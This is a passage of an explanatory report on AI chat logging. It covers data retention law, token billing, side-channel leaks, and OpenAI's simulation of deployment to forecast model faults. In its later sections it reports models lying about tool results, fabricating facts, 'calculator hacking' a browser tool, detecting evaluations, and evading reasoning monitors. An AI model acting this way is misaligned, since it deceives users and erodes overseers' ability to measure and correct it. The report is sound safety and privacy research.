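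If a rejected applicant asks a company after two months to erase all their data, the company can probably keep the event record until the six months are up. It may also be able to keep the text if "logs" includes the text, or if it needs the text for another reason, such as defending a legal claim.

Regulators have promised guidance on these points. In January 2026 the EDPB and EDPS wrote that the EDPB and the Commission were preparing joint guidelines on the two laws, for publication later that year. The guidelines had not appeared by mid-2026, when IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported that a first draft might come soon and a final version by the end of the year. The definition of personal data is also under negotiation. On 21 October the EU's member states agreed their position on a wider package of changes to digital law, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).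 White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they want to keep the GDPR's existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament. If an operator designs its logs on the assumption that coded data is anonymous for its suppliers, the legislators and the EDPB may still decide otherwise.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

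The United States has no general federal law like the GDPR, so the rules for a prompt log depend on the industry and the state. Under the Security Rule of HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, health insurers and their contractors must have mechanisms to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic health information. An American insurer would have to be able to see, for instance, which employee opened the IVF conversation, but would not have to copy the conversation into the audit log, so here too the duty concerns events. The rule does not list the fields to record. HIPAA requires insurers and their contractors to keep the Security Rule's required documentation for six years, but it is debatable whether this includes routine audit logs.

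California's Consumer Privacy Act is closer to the European principles. Covered businesses may collect, use and keep personal information only as reasonably necessary and proportionate to their purposes, and must tell consumers how long they intend to keep each category or how they decide. The Act largely exempts health information that HIPAA already protects, so it matters more for a shop's chatbot than for a health insurer's.

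Federal wiretap law generally permits recording a conversation if one party consents, while California requires the consent of all parties. An operator that records its own chat is a party to it, but an outside gateway or observability firm may not be. Plaintiffs have argued that such firms are eavesdropping, and courts have disagreed about whether a firm must actually use the text for its own purposes to count as an eavesdropper, or only be able to. European law similarly distinguishes processors from controllers. In both places, an operator is safer if its contract bars the outside firm from using the conversations for anything except the operator's service, and if users learn about the recording before they type.

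The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's main principles when it left the EU. On 8 October 2026 its regulator, the Information Commission, published expectations for developers of generative AI models, including on transparency, lawful basis and people's rights over their data. In *Mind the gap*, Jameson finds these expectations broadly in line with the EDPB's guidance, with differences in practical detail, documentation and the treatment of sensitive data. Because they are written for model developers, an operator deciding how long to keep its prompts has to work mainly from the general principles.

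## What token counts, costs and timings show, and what they leak

The health insurer can use token counts and timings to work out what every conversation cost and notice several kinds of fault, without reading what its customers typed. The same data can also be used to infer something about the conversations, although far less than an eavesdropper on the network can learn.

### The cost of a call

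Providers usually set separate prices for ordinary input, cached input and output. In Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, output costs five times as much as ordinary input for every model listed, while input read from a cache costs a tenth of the ordinary price or less, because the provider has already processed it. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, calculate the expected cost of a call as follows:

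cost = (input − cached) × input price + cached × cached price + output × output price

Here "input" means the total, including cached tokens. OpenAI reports this total directly. Anthropic's input field leaves out tokens read from or written to the cache, so an operator has to add those two counts to it to get the total. Logging libraries that follow OpenTelemetry should do this addition themselves where necessary.

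The insurer's first call about IVF used 1,840 input tokens, 1,500 of them cached, and 46 output tokens. If a million tokens cost $2 for ordinary input, $0.20 for cached input and $10 for output, the 340 uncached input tokens cost $0.00068, the cached ones $0.00030 and the output $0.00046, for a total of $0.00144. A program that treated the 1,840 as excluding cached tokens would charge for the 1,500 twice and get $0.00444, about three times the correct amount.

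The insurer can use the session identifier to add up usage across a whole conversation. In this example, the customer asks two more questions after the first, and only the standing instructions are cached.

| Call | Uncached input | Cached input | Output | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model asks for the policy look-up | 340 | 1,500 | 46 | $0.00144 |
| Model reads the result and answers | 500 | 1,500 | 120 | $0.00250 |
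| Second question | 650 | 1,500 | 100 | $0.00260 |
| Third question | 800 | 1,500 | 90 | $0.00280 |
| Session | 2,290 | 6,000 | 356 | $0.00934 |

The uncached input grows as the conversation gets longer. Without a cache, the session would cost $0.02014, and 100,000 such sessions a month would cost $2,014 instead of $934.

Some providers also charge for writing text to the cache. For its models from GPT-5.6 onwards, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the ordinary input price for tokens it keeps for at least 30 minutes, and 2.5 times for tokens it keeps for at least 12 hours. These rates replace the ordinary price, so the operator has to subtract the cache-write tokens from the ordinary input and add a separate term for them to the formula. The example above assumes that an earlier customer's call had already filled the cache.

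### What an operator can spot without any text

Most of these signs are only useful in comparison with what is normal for the product, and each has an innocent explanation.

| Problem | Sign in the metadata | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| An agent stuck in a loop | Dozens of model calls in one trace, with input growing at each | A long task |
| A stolen key or abused account | A sudden jump in one user's tokens, perhaps at odd hours | A new project or a scheduled job |
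| A cache that has stopped working | A falling share of cached input | Quiet hours, in which cached text expires |
| Answers that break off | "Length" as the reason the model stopped | A limit the operator set on purpose |
| Slow or failing calls | Longer durations, more timeouts and error codes | Longer answers, which take longer to write |
| A changed model | A new name in the field for the model that answered | An update the provider announced |

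Agent loops should have an automatic limit because their cost grows much faster than the number of steps. If an agent's input starts at 2,000 tokens and grows by 300 at each step, ten steps use 33,500 input tokens and a hundred use 1,685,000, about fifty times as many. A cap on calls or spending per trace stops the loop without anyone having to know what the agent was working on.

OpenAI recommends monitoring the cache by dividing cached tokens by total input tokens, which gives 72% for the insurer's session. A drop often comes from a small programming change, because the cache works only if the beginning of the prompt is identical each time. Anthropic gives the example of a timestamp inside the section marked for caching, which makes each request write a new copy to the cache and never read an old one. If this happened to the insurer's standing instructions, with each write charged at 1.25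 times the input price, the session would cost $0.02314, more than with no cache. The answers would look the same, so the bill and the token counts might be the only signs. Both companies offer tools that compare two requests and report why the cache missed. OpenAI's tool needs only the identifier of an earlier response that should have matched.

The insurer will find it harder to establish that a model has changed if it buys access through a gateway, because the gateway may fill in the model's name itself. Lin and colleagues looked for indirect signs by running the same 25-turn conversation five times on each of ten commercial gateways. With GPT-4o, OpenAI's own service drew 48.7% of the input from its cache and returned a single "system fingerprint", a code that usually changes when the model behind the service does. One gateway drew only 4.2% from the cache and returned four different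 fingerprints. It may have switched models or quietly dropped part of the conversation, and these figures aren't enough to determine which.

Their better evidence came from a classifier they trained to recognise 24 models by their answers to 55 test questions. It attributed 97% of the answers from the official GPT-5 service to GPT-5, but only 13% of those that one gateway sold under that name. An operator can run such a test without storing customers' text, because it writes the questions itself. But *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) points out that a gateway may switch models for only some requests, so a few questions can miss the substitution. Other researchers have also trained a weaker model to imitate the fingerprint of a stronger one.

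### A false answer with a normal record

Suppose the policy look-up shows that the plan covers one cycle of IVF and that the customer used it in March. The model should answer that the plan won't pay for a second cycle, but it writes just as fluently that the plan will. Either answer could take 120 tokens and three seconds. In both cases the call costs $0.00250, the look-up succeeds, the model stops normally and no error occurs, so no threshold on any of these fields could separate the wrong answer from the right one.

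The customer's behaviour after the answer may not help either. A customer who gets a confusing reply tends to ask again, which adds calls to the session, but one who gets a clear and welcome reply closes the window. If that reply is wrong, the insurer may not find out until the clinic sends its invoice.

*If you cannot store user prompts, what metadata is still useful*, a post on a forum for AI developers, suggests recording a few more facts about each call, such as whether the output passed a format check, how many documents a search returned and whether the program retried. These would reveal an answer given after an empty search, for example, but not the IVF error, because the search worked and the format was right. The post also warns that such categories can leak information if they are too specific.

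### Checking the provider's count

The calculations so far take the provider's token counts as given. Customers pay based on those counts but often can't check them, so researchers have begun to study how a provider could cheat. They have shown that overcharging is possible and profitable, but not that any major provider does it.

The same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Damascus", which a model might produce as "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus" and charge for four tokens instead of two, and the customer would see the same word.

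One remedy would be to make providers disclose how probable each token was, so that customers could spot an implausible split. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that a provider can't expect to find the longest plausible split efficiently, but they also built a shortcut that finds splits long enough to be worth the computing cost. They conclude that the incentive to report longer splits disappears only if a token's price is proportional to the number of characters in it, and they propose charging by the character. Customers can count characters if they can see the text.

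With reasoning models they mostly can't, because these models write intermediate steps before they answer, and providers bill the steps as output but usually return only a summary of them. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) shows a call that used 2,624 reasoning tokens. At the prices above, those tokens alone would cost $0.026, nearly three times as much as the insurer's whole session.

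Researchers have proposed several ways to audit the reasoning token counts that providers report. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* proposes PALACE, which uses a trained model to estimate from the prompt and answer how long the reasoning should have been, and flags reports that differ too much from the estimate. In another audit, CoIn, the provider commits to a record of the reasoning and an auditor examines samples from it. A third applies a statistical test to counts over many requests.

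Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, tested all three against a simulated dishonest provider, which evaded each one. In the worst case, the provider could inflate an honest bill of $100 to about $1,569 without detection. Even when customers could read the reasoning in full, it could still report about 51% too many tokens. All three share a weakness, which is that they rely on evidence the provider supplies. Hoque and colleagues argue that an audit needs evidence from outside the provider's control, such as attestation by secure hardware, a cryptographic proof of the computation, or a third party that runs the request again. For now, a customer who distrusts a count of hidden tokens can do little more than compare it with past calls of the same kind.

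An accurate token count can also hide a problem, because whoever runs the service can make the model write more. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of doing this on four open-weight models. All of them raised the average length of answers at least tenfold, while accuracy fell by only about two percentage points on average. The tenfold figure is less alarming given that the test used multiple-choice questions, and some of the normal answers were only a few tokens long. A customer would be much more likely to notice a tenfold increase in a two-page letter.

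Chen and colleagues detect such padding by sending each question twice, once unchanged and once with an added prompt for a longer answer. The second answer should be much longer unless the service already pads its answers, which leaves little room to add more. With 20 questions, the method's detection score averaged 85.1%, combining tests in which the service padded anywhere from none to all of its answers. The average false alarm rate was below 2%.

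The researchers then tried the method on 15 third-party services selling access to GPT models, and it flagged seven. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove intent. A service whose hidden instructions ask the model to be thorough, to improve quality, might well produce the same result, and none of the instructions used to measure false alarms asked for longer answers.

Some checks are much simpler. Lin and colleagues recalculated the GPT-4o bills from the ten gateways in their study, using published prices and the token counts the gateways reported. Eight bills matched, and the other two were 7.6% and 62.8% too high. If the provider publishes its method of splitting text into tokens, an operator can also count the tokens in a visible answer when the call is made, store that count with the reported one, and discard the answer.

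### What an eavesdropper can learn from encrypted traffic

Encryption hides the words of a message but not its approximate size or the time it was sent. This matters for chatbots because most of them stream their answers, sending each piece as soon as the model produces it.

*What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) showed that someone watching the network could reconstruct some of an AI assistant's encrypted responses from the lengths of their tokens. Many services at the time sent one token per message without padding, so the size of each encrypted message revealed the token's length. "I have an itchy rash", for example, becomes 1, 4, 2, 5, 4. Many other sentences fit those lengths, but an assistant is likely to write only a few of them. The researchers trained a language model to turn sequences of lengths back into text, using each sentence it had recovered as context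 for the next. The model also learned the stock phrases of the assistant under attack. The researchers reconstructed 29% of responses accurately and inferred the topic of 55%. The attack worked on services from OpenAI and Microsoft, among others. An attacker could often guess the user's question from the assistant's answer.

Cloudflare responded by adding text of random length to each message. Other companies were already sending several tokens at a time. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, then tested whether an attacker could still recognise a conversation's topic without recovering the words. The two Microsoft researchers chose the legality of money laundering as the topic. They wrote 100 versions of the question and put each one to 28 models about 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to identify the money-laundering conversations from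 the sizes and timings of the encrypted messages. The tests included versions of the question that were not in the training data.

For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97% on a measure that combines how many target conversations it finds with how many of its alarms are correct. Google's models scored around 82 to 84% and Amazon's 71 to 78%. McDonald and Bar Or also estimated that if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the topic, an attacker could catch a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms, again for 17 models. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment used fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions, too few to establish how rare false alarms would be among millions of real conversations. The study also covered a single topic and only one question per conversation, although longer conversations might reveal more to an attacker.

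OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined or never replied. The fixes only partly help. Random padding of the kind OpenAI and Microsoft adopted lowered the attack's score against one model from 97.5% to 92.9%, and sending five tokens at a time lowered it against another from 98.2% to 94.8%. Inserting fake messages had a similar effect but doubled or tripled the traffic. McDonald and Bar Or thought that padding probably made the attacks then known impractical.

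*NetEcho* (2025) examined defences that companies had already deployed and still recovered, on average, about 70% of the information in each conversation from medical and legal applications. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, used encrypted traffic to infer which model was answering, the category of the prompt and the task that a group of AI agents was carrying out. Rewording the prompts weakened the signal but did not remove it. However, *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) notes that the attacker needs a place on the network path and classifiers trained for each provider, and gets only a probable answer.

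### How far this carries over to a log

An eavesdropper on the insurer's first call could record up to 46 message sizes and the gaps between them. The insurer's log has one output token count, 46, and one duration, 2.8 seconds. Nobody can rebuild a sentence from those two numbers, so the results of Weiss and colleagues and of McDonald and Bar Or don't apply to an ordinary log. They would apply if the log stored the size and time of every streamed piece, and an engineer might switch on that kind of logging to investigate slow responses.

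A single total can still reveal what an answer was about when the possible answers differ in length. In *Time Will Tell*, Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) inferred the target language of a translation from the number of output tokens, with more than 75% precision on three models. In classification tasks, they identified the category with more than 70% precision. Both tasks have a limited set of possible results, as does an assistant that gives one of a few standard replies. If the insurer's standard reply about fertility treatment is always 212 tokens long, logging that count reveals almost as much as logging the topic.

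Leaks are less obvious in open-ended conversations. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) gave six models a secret digit along with ordinary user requests, and tried to infer the digit from features of the responses other than the digits in them. All six models leaked a statistically significant amount. For GPT-5.4, the strongest clue was the length of the response. Length can therefore depend on something the model never mentions, but a test with one digit under controlled conditions doesn't show that length would reveal a customer's diagnosis.

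The closest test of a stored log concerns a different field, the model name. Many gateways now include a router, which sends easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to a stronger model. Because the router chooses based on the prompt, the model name carries information about the prompt. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (Teng-Ruei Chen, 2026) measured this leakage using 1.7 million real requests from two public chat collections. When one router was set to send half of all requests to the stronger model, it sent requests involving harassment or self-harm there 19 percentage points less often than other requests of similar length.

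One routing choice reveals little about a person, but many together reveal more. Given one user who often asked medical questions and one who never did, Chen could tell which was which 71% of the time after 20 requests, compared with 50% by guessing. The result is tentative because it fell short of the 75% threshold Chen had set in advance, and the automated labels for medical questions had failed an accuracy check. When the router sorted requests by subject and the log recorded its "health" label, the figure rose to 92%, which Chen considers an upper estimate.

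The records needed for this are common. Chen surveyed eleven gateways, routers and cloud platforms and found at least six that can store the model and the caller for each request while content logging is off. Two of them, OpenRouter and LiteLLM, do so by default. In an OpenRouter organisation, every member can see the model, cost and timing of everyone else's requests. These records may be kept longer than the text. Helicone's self-hosted version deletes prompts and responses after three months but sets no time limit on the metadata.

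The cached-token count can also reveal what other users have written. OpenAI warns that a user could submit guesses at other people's text and watch for cache hits, which would confirm that matching text had been submitted before. Giving each customer a separate cache key helps prevent this, but customers then can't share the cached instructions, so the insurer in the worked example would lose some of its saving.

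Routers are harder to fix. Chen removed the difference between sensitive and ordinary requests by adjusting the router separately for each topic, which lowered accuracy on a benchmark by at most 0.2 percentage points. But this requires the operator to classify every request accurately by sensitive topic, and with a cheap classifier only half of the difference disappeared. Keeping each conversation on one model barely helped. An operator can more easily limit what it stores. Once the insurer's finance department has the totals for each model and day that it needs to check the bill, it no longer needs the sequence of models that answered customer_20418.

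## Replaying logged conversations to predict how a new model will behave

The wrong answer about IVF did not show up in the token counts, so the insurer could only have caught it by reading the text. Whether that justifies storing conversations depends on how much an operator can learn from the text that simpler evidence would miss. In June 2026, OpenAI published the most detailed test of this, using a method it calls deployment simulation. OpenAI took the openings of logged ChatGPT conversations, had a newer model write the next reply, and counted the faults in those replies. It then compared the counts with how the newer model behaved with real users.

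Developers usually test a model before release with prompts they wrote themselves or chose because they are likely to cause trouble. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues give three reasons in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* why these tests are a poor guide to how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use. The prompts may not cover everything people ask, they are deliberately harder than normal traffic, and models can often detect that they are being tested, which may change their behavior. Conversation openings sampled at random from a log should avoid these problems or at least reduce them.

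### The five steps

Suppose the insurer wants to replace model-a with model-b in its chat assistant. Following OpenAI's method, it would do this:

1. **Sample conversation openings.** The insurer picks customers' messages at random from recent conversations with model-a. It keeps each message with everything that came before it and discards everything after it. One opening might end with the question about a second round of IVF.
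2. **Regenerate the next reply.** Model-b answers each opening, with the same standing instructions and tools as in the live product.
3. **Audit for new faults.** An automated search goes through the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. **Estimate rates.** For each fault on the list, the insurer writes a grader, a language model instructed to judge whether a response shows that fault. It then fixes the graders' instructions and counts how many replies they flag.
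5. **Check after release.** Once customers are using model-b, the insurer runs the same graders on real conversations and compares the rates.

The last two steps must use the same graders, because otherwise a difference in rates might come from the graders. The check therefore compares one set of grades with another. A grader that overlooks half of all invented facts will do so both before and after release, so the forecast can still look perfect.

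OpenAI simulates only one reply per opening. In early experiments, letting the conversation continue for several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

### What OpenAI compared

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million de-identified conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. GPT-5 Thinking did the grading.

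The researchers tracked 20 faults. Eleven concern content that the model should not produce, such as hate, help with violent crime, or replies that encourage a user to depend on it emotionally. The other nine include lying about what a tool returned, inventing facts, and claiming that unfinished work is done. For these nine, the grader also read the model's reasoning.

They compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One used OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" tests, which cover nine of the content faults and consist of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other used each fault's rate under the previous model as the prediction for the new one. An operator who has kept the old counts can make this second forecast with almost no extra work.

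The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered predictions on 6 March 2026, just before the release. They then improved the simulation, registered new predictions on 20 April and looked at the real results a day later. The main GPT-5.4 forecasts are therefore blind, but OpenAI did not have them in this form when it decided to release the model.

### How good the forecasts were

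OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecasting error of a factor of 1.5. If a fault actually occurs 10 times in 100,000 responses, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. The table shows some results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Fault | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
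| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows the method's best result. GPT-5.4 misstated or invented tool results three times as often as its predecessor, and the simulation predicted this increase almost exactly. However, the simulation entirely missed a similar increase in replies that encouraged emotional reliance.

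Across 60 forecasts for three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some faults are hundreds of times more common than others, so a forecast that repeated the old rates would probably have correlated well too.

The comparison with Challenging Prompts is more informative. Among the nine content faults, there were 13 cases in which the real rate changed by at least 1.5 times from one model to the next. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where its prompts had produced no failures from any model and so gave no direction. The simulation's lead narrows to 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10 when extremism is excluded, and to 20 out of 27 against 16 out of 27 when small changes are counted along with the large ones.

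It did not clearly beat the assumption that nothing would change. Williams and colleagues had registered this as their main hypothesis, and it failed (p = 0.66). They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count. If a forecast gives a fault the rate p, and the graders then find K cases in N responses, the penalty per response is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

The simulation had a lower penalty than the no-change forecast for 11 of the 20 faults, but its average penalty was slightly higher. The average would have favoured the simulation if fabricated facts had been left out, because common faults weigh most in this score and the simulation's forecast for that fault was much too low. The researchers had also copied the old rate for fabricated facts into their registration as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look worse than it was. They found the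 mistake after seeing the results and corrected it, to their own disadvantage.

Another correction made the Challenging Prompts estimates stronger. The simulation still predicted rates better for six of the nine faults (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not count this as a confirmed hypothesis because this correction also came after the results were known.

They point out that the simulation did better on large changes, which matter most. For eight of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer than the no-change forecast. But a forecast of no change is bound to be wrong for those faults, and nobody knows before a release which ones they will be. An operator deciding whether to store text for this purpose can expect a useful warning of some large changes, but not much improvement on last month's counts for everything else.

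### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

GPT-5.1 introduced a fault that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues knew of no other significant new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT traffic over the whole period. Their automated audit found the fault in a simulation of GPT-5.1's release, so OpenAI could have known about it before the release.

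This result is encouraging because nobody had written a test for the fault. A model can also show a new fault when it replies to an old conversation that contained no trace of that fault. But this is a single success with a fairly common fault, and the researchers ran the audit retrospectively.

Calculator hacking was also the simulation's least accurate prediction for GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The old rate of 11.0 would have been a better estimate, too low by a factor of only about three.

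To find out where such errors come from, Williams and colleagues ran a second simulation, in which GPT-5.4 answered openings from its own conversations rather than from GPT-5.2's. This splits the error into two parts:

forecast ÷ real rate = (forecast ÷ rate on GPT-5.4's own openings) × (rate on GPT-5.4's own openings ÷ real rate)

The first part comes from differences between the old and new prompts. The second comes from differences between the simulated environment and the real product, since the model and prompts are now the same. The two parts can partly cancel each other out.

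Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay environment and the live product. With a perfect copy of the product, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated the simulated replies differently from the real ones. They have since fixed it but have not yet shown how much the fix improves the forecasts.

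The prompt part matters more for an operator's retention period, and it was fairly small. Conversations with one model were still a good basis for predicting how the next would behave. The typical fault's rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, but OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during those weeks, so the comparison is uncertain. Williams and colleagues sampled from long periods and concluded that using only the most recent traffic might have worked better. These results don't suggest that an operator needs several years of conversations to test a new model.

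### Whether the model can tell

If a model behaves well only when a conversation looks like a test to it, test results won't predict how it behaves with real users. Williams and colleagues therefore measured how much real conversations, simulated ones and ordinary tests looked like tests to GPT-5.2.

| Measure | Real conversations | Simulation | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, classifies the conversation as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
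| The model's reasoning mentions that someone may be evaluating its alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests |
| The model reasons about who is overseeing it and how | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The separate copy mostly recognised the ordinary tests by their format, such as exam questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests came largely from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

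Two of the rates are somewhat lower in the simulation than in reality. A comment on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that models get suspicious when a tool fails or a file has changed unexpectedly, and that this may happen less in the simulation.

GPT-5.2 was answering openings from its own conversations, so the earlier replies were in its own style. In a real forecast, an older model would have written those replies, and the newer model might detect the difference. The study doesn't report awareness rates for that case.

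The advantage over ordinary tests has probably grown since then. The news site Transformer reported that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found so much evaluation awareness in GPT-6 Astra that it did not consider low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) relayed OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs of evaluation awareness. OpenAI still listed deployment simulation among its methods in *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026.

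### How many conversations it takes to see a rare fault

Suppose a fault occurs in a fraction p of conversations. A randomly chosen conversation is free of it with probability 1 − p, and N independent ones are all free of it with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of seeing at least one case is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

To make this 95%, N has to be ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p). The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p, so

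N ≈ 3 ÷ p

The last column of the table assumes that the insurer has 100,000 conversations a month and keeps all of them.

| The fault occurs once in | Conversations needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 day |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 9 days |
| 100,000 | 300,000 | 3 months |
| 10 million | 30 million | 25 years |

An automated audit may overlook a fault that appears only once in the sample, or treat it as a fluke. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably find a new fault if the sample contained at least ten cases of it. Allowing for up to ten different new faults at once, they calculated that 700,000 conversations were enough to find any fault more common than about 1 in 35,000. At that rate the sample would contain 20 cases on average, so the rule becomes N ≈ 20 ÷ p, where N is the number of conversations and p is the rate of the fault. They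 found no new fault in GPT-5.4's real conversations, but this is little evidence about faults rarer than 1 in 35,000.

Measuring how common a fault is takes even more text. The typical random error in a count is about its square root, so an error of around 10% requires 100 expected cases, and N has to be about 100 ÷ p. A monthly sample of 100,000 conversations is large enough for that precision if the fault occurs in 1 in 1,000 conversations. If it occurs in 1 in 100,000, the sample contains one case on average, and the next month's count could easily be zero or three with no change in the model.

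Graders' mistakes add to the problem. If a grader wrongly flags one good response in 10,000 and the fault occurs in one response in 100,000, the grader will raise about ten false alarms for every real case, and someone has to read every flagged response.

### What this means for sampling and deletion

For faults of around 1 in 1,000, the insurer needs only a few thousand openings. It could draw 3% of a month's conversations at random and delete the rest as soon as customers no longer need them. Keeping all the text for 30 days would let it find faults as rare as about 1 in 33,000. Keeping it for six months would lower that to 1 in 200,000, roughly the limit OpenAI gives for its own experiments. The insurer would then hold six times as much of its customers' health information, and still could not expect to see a disaster that happens once in ten million conversations. For disasters that rare,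 Williams and colleagues recommend tests that deliberately provoke the model.

The insurer can check a large N for faults in its current model without storing conversations for long. It can grade each month's conversations, save the counts and delete the text. After a year it will have checked 1.2 million conversations without ever holding more than a month's worth. Replaying, however, requires the insurer to have all the openings when the new model arrives. It can still delete them after the test, apart from a few examples of each fault that its engineers need for repairs.

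The insurer can also have the new model answer each opening several times. This helps reveal faults that appear at random, but it doesn't test the model in new situations. For example, a thousand answers to a question about IVF won't show how the model handles one about bereavement.

Sampling more heavily where faults are likely reduces the number of conversations needed to find one. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 conversations, and half of all cases fall within the 1% of conversations that an automatic filter marks as risky. The rate among marked conversations is then 1 in 2,000, so the insurer needs 6,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing a case, compared with 300,000 conversations sampled at random. To estimate the overall rate, it then has to give the marked conversations less weight, in proportion to how much it oversampled them. Williams and colleagues suggest this approach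 for future versions. However, the conversations worth keeping longest are likely to be the most private.

The formula assumes that the sample is random and the conversations are independent. If the insurer deletes a random 90% of its log, it becomes less able to detect rare behavior, but its estimates remain unbiased. If customers mainly delete conversations that embarrassed them, the remaining ones are no longer typical, and storing more of them won't correct the bias. Conversations from the same customer are also not independent, so a thousand from one person provide much less information than a thousand from different people.

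In Europe, purpose limitation also applies to reusing old conversations to test a new model. If model-b comes from a different provider, the replay sends those conversations to a company that was not involved in them.

### Whose conversations are missing

OpenAI used only conversations from people whose settings allow it to use their data to improve its models. It excluded Temporary Chats, which users choose when they don't want a conversation in their history, and traffic from its own employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding assistant Codex. For technical reasons, it also excluded conversations with attached files. Before the analysis, software removed account identifiers and identifying details from the text.

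The forecasts and the real rates both come from this restricted group, so their agreement shows that the method works for these users, but not that the rates hold for anyone else. People who opt out or open a Temporary Chat may well do so because they are about to write about an illness or a crime, and some of the 20 faults are more likely on those subjects. It's hard to say whether this makes the totals too high or too low.

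The gap is larger for businesses. The insurer's own assistant reaches its model through an API, with its own instructions and tools, and the study included none of that traffic. A rate of 322 fabricated facts per 100,000 ChatGPT responses is therefore weak evidence of how often the same model would get an insurance policy wrong. To forecast how its own product will behave, the insurer has to use its own conversations or find a substitute.

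### Donated conversations as a substitute

One possible substitute is WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024, researchers gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish their anonymised transcripts. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation using 100,000 of these conversations as openings.

The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with recent private logs to a factor of 2.44 with WildChat. In 63.9% of comparisons, the WildChat simulation correctly predicted which of two models would show less of a given fault, compared with 50% for guessing. The simulation is accurate enough to show roughly which faults are common and which are rare, but not to decide between two similar models.

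*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 faults. The predicted rates had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Replaying WildChat conversations reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real rate, although that fault appeared more than a year after the last WildChat conversation.

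Companies also rarely show outside researchers a model's full reasoning, but this turned out to matter less than one might expect. When the graders could no longer read the reasoning, the average error for the misalignment faults rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0 in Sheahan and Carroll's study. It rose from 2.5 to 3.1 in the study by Williams and colleagues, who tested fewer models, but that difference was not statistically significant. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled. That makes sense, because a grader can hardly tell that a model is hiding its doubts without seeing them.

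Access to a model's reasoning may also be becoming somewhat less useful. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and according to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. If a grader relies on a model's reasoning to spot deceit, the measured rate of deceit could fall while the deceit continues.

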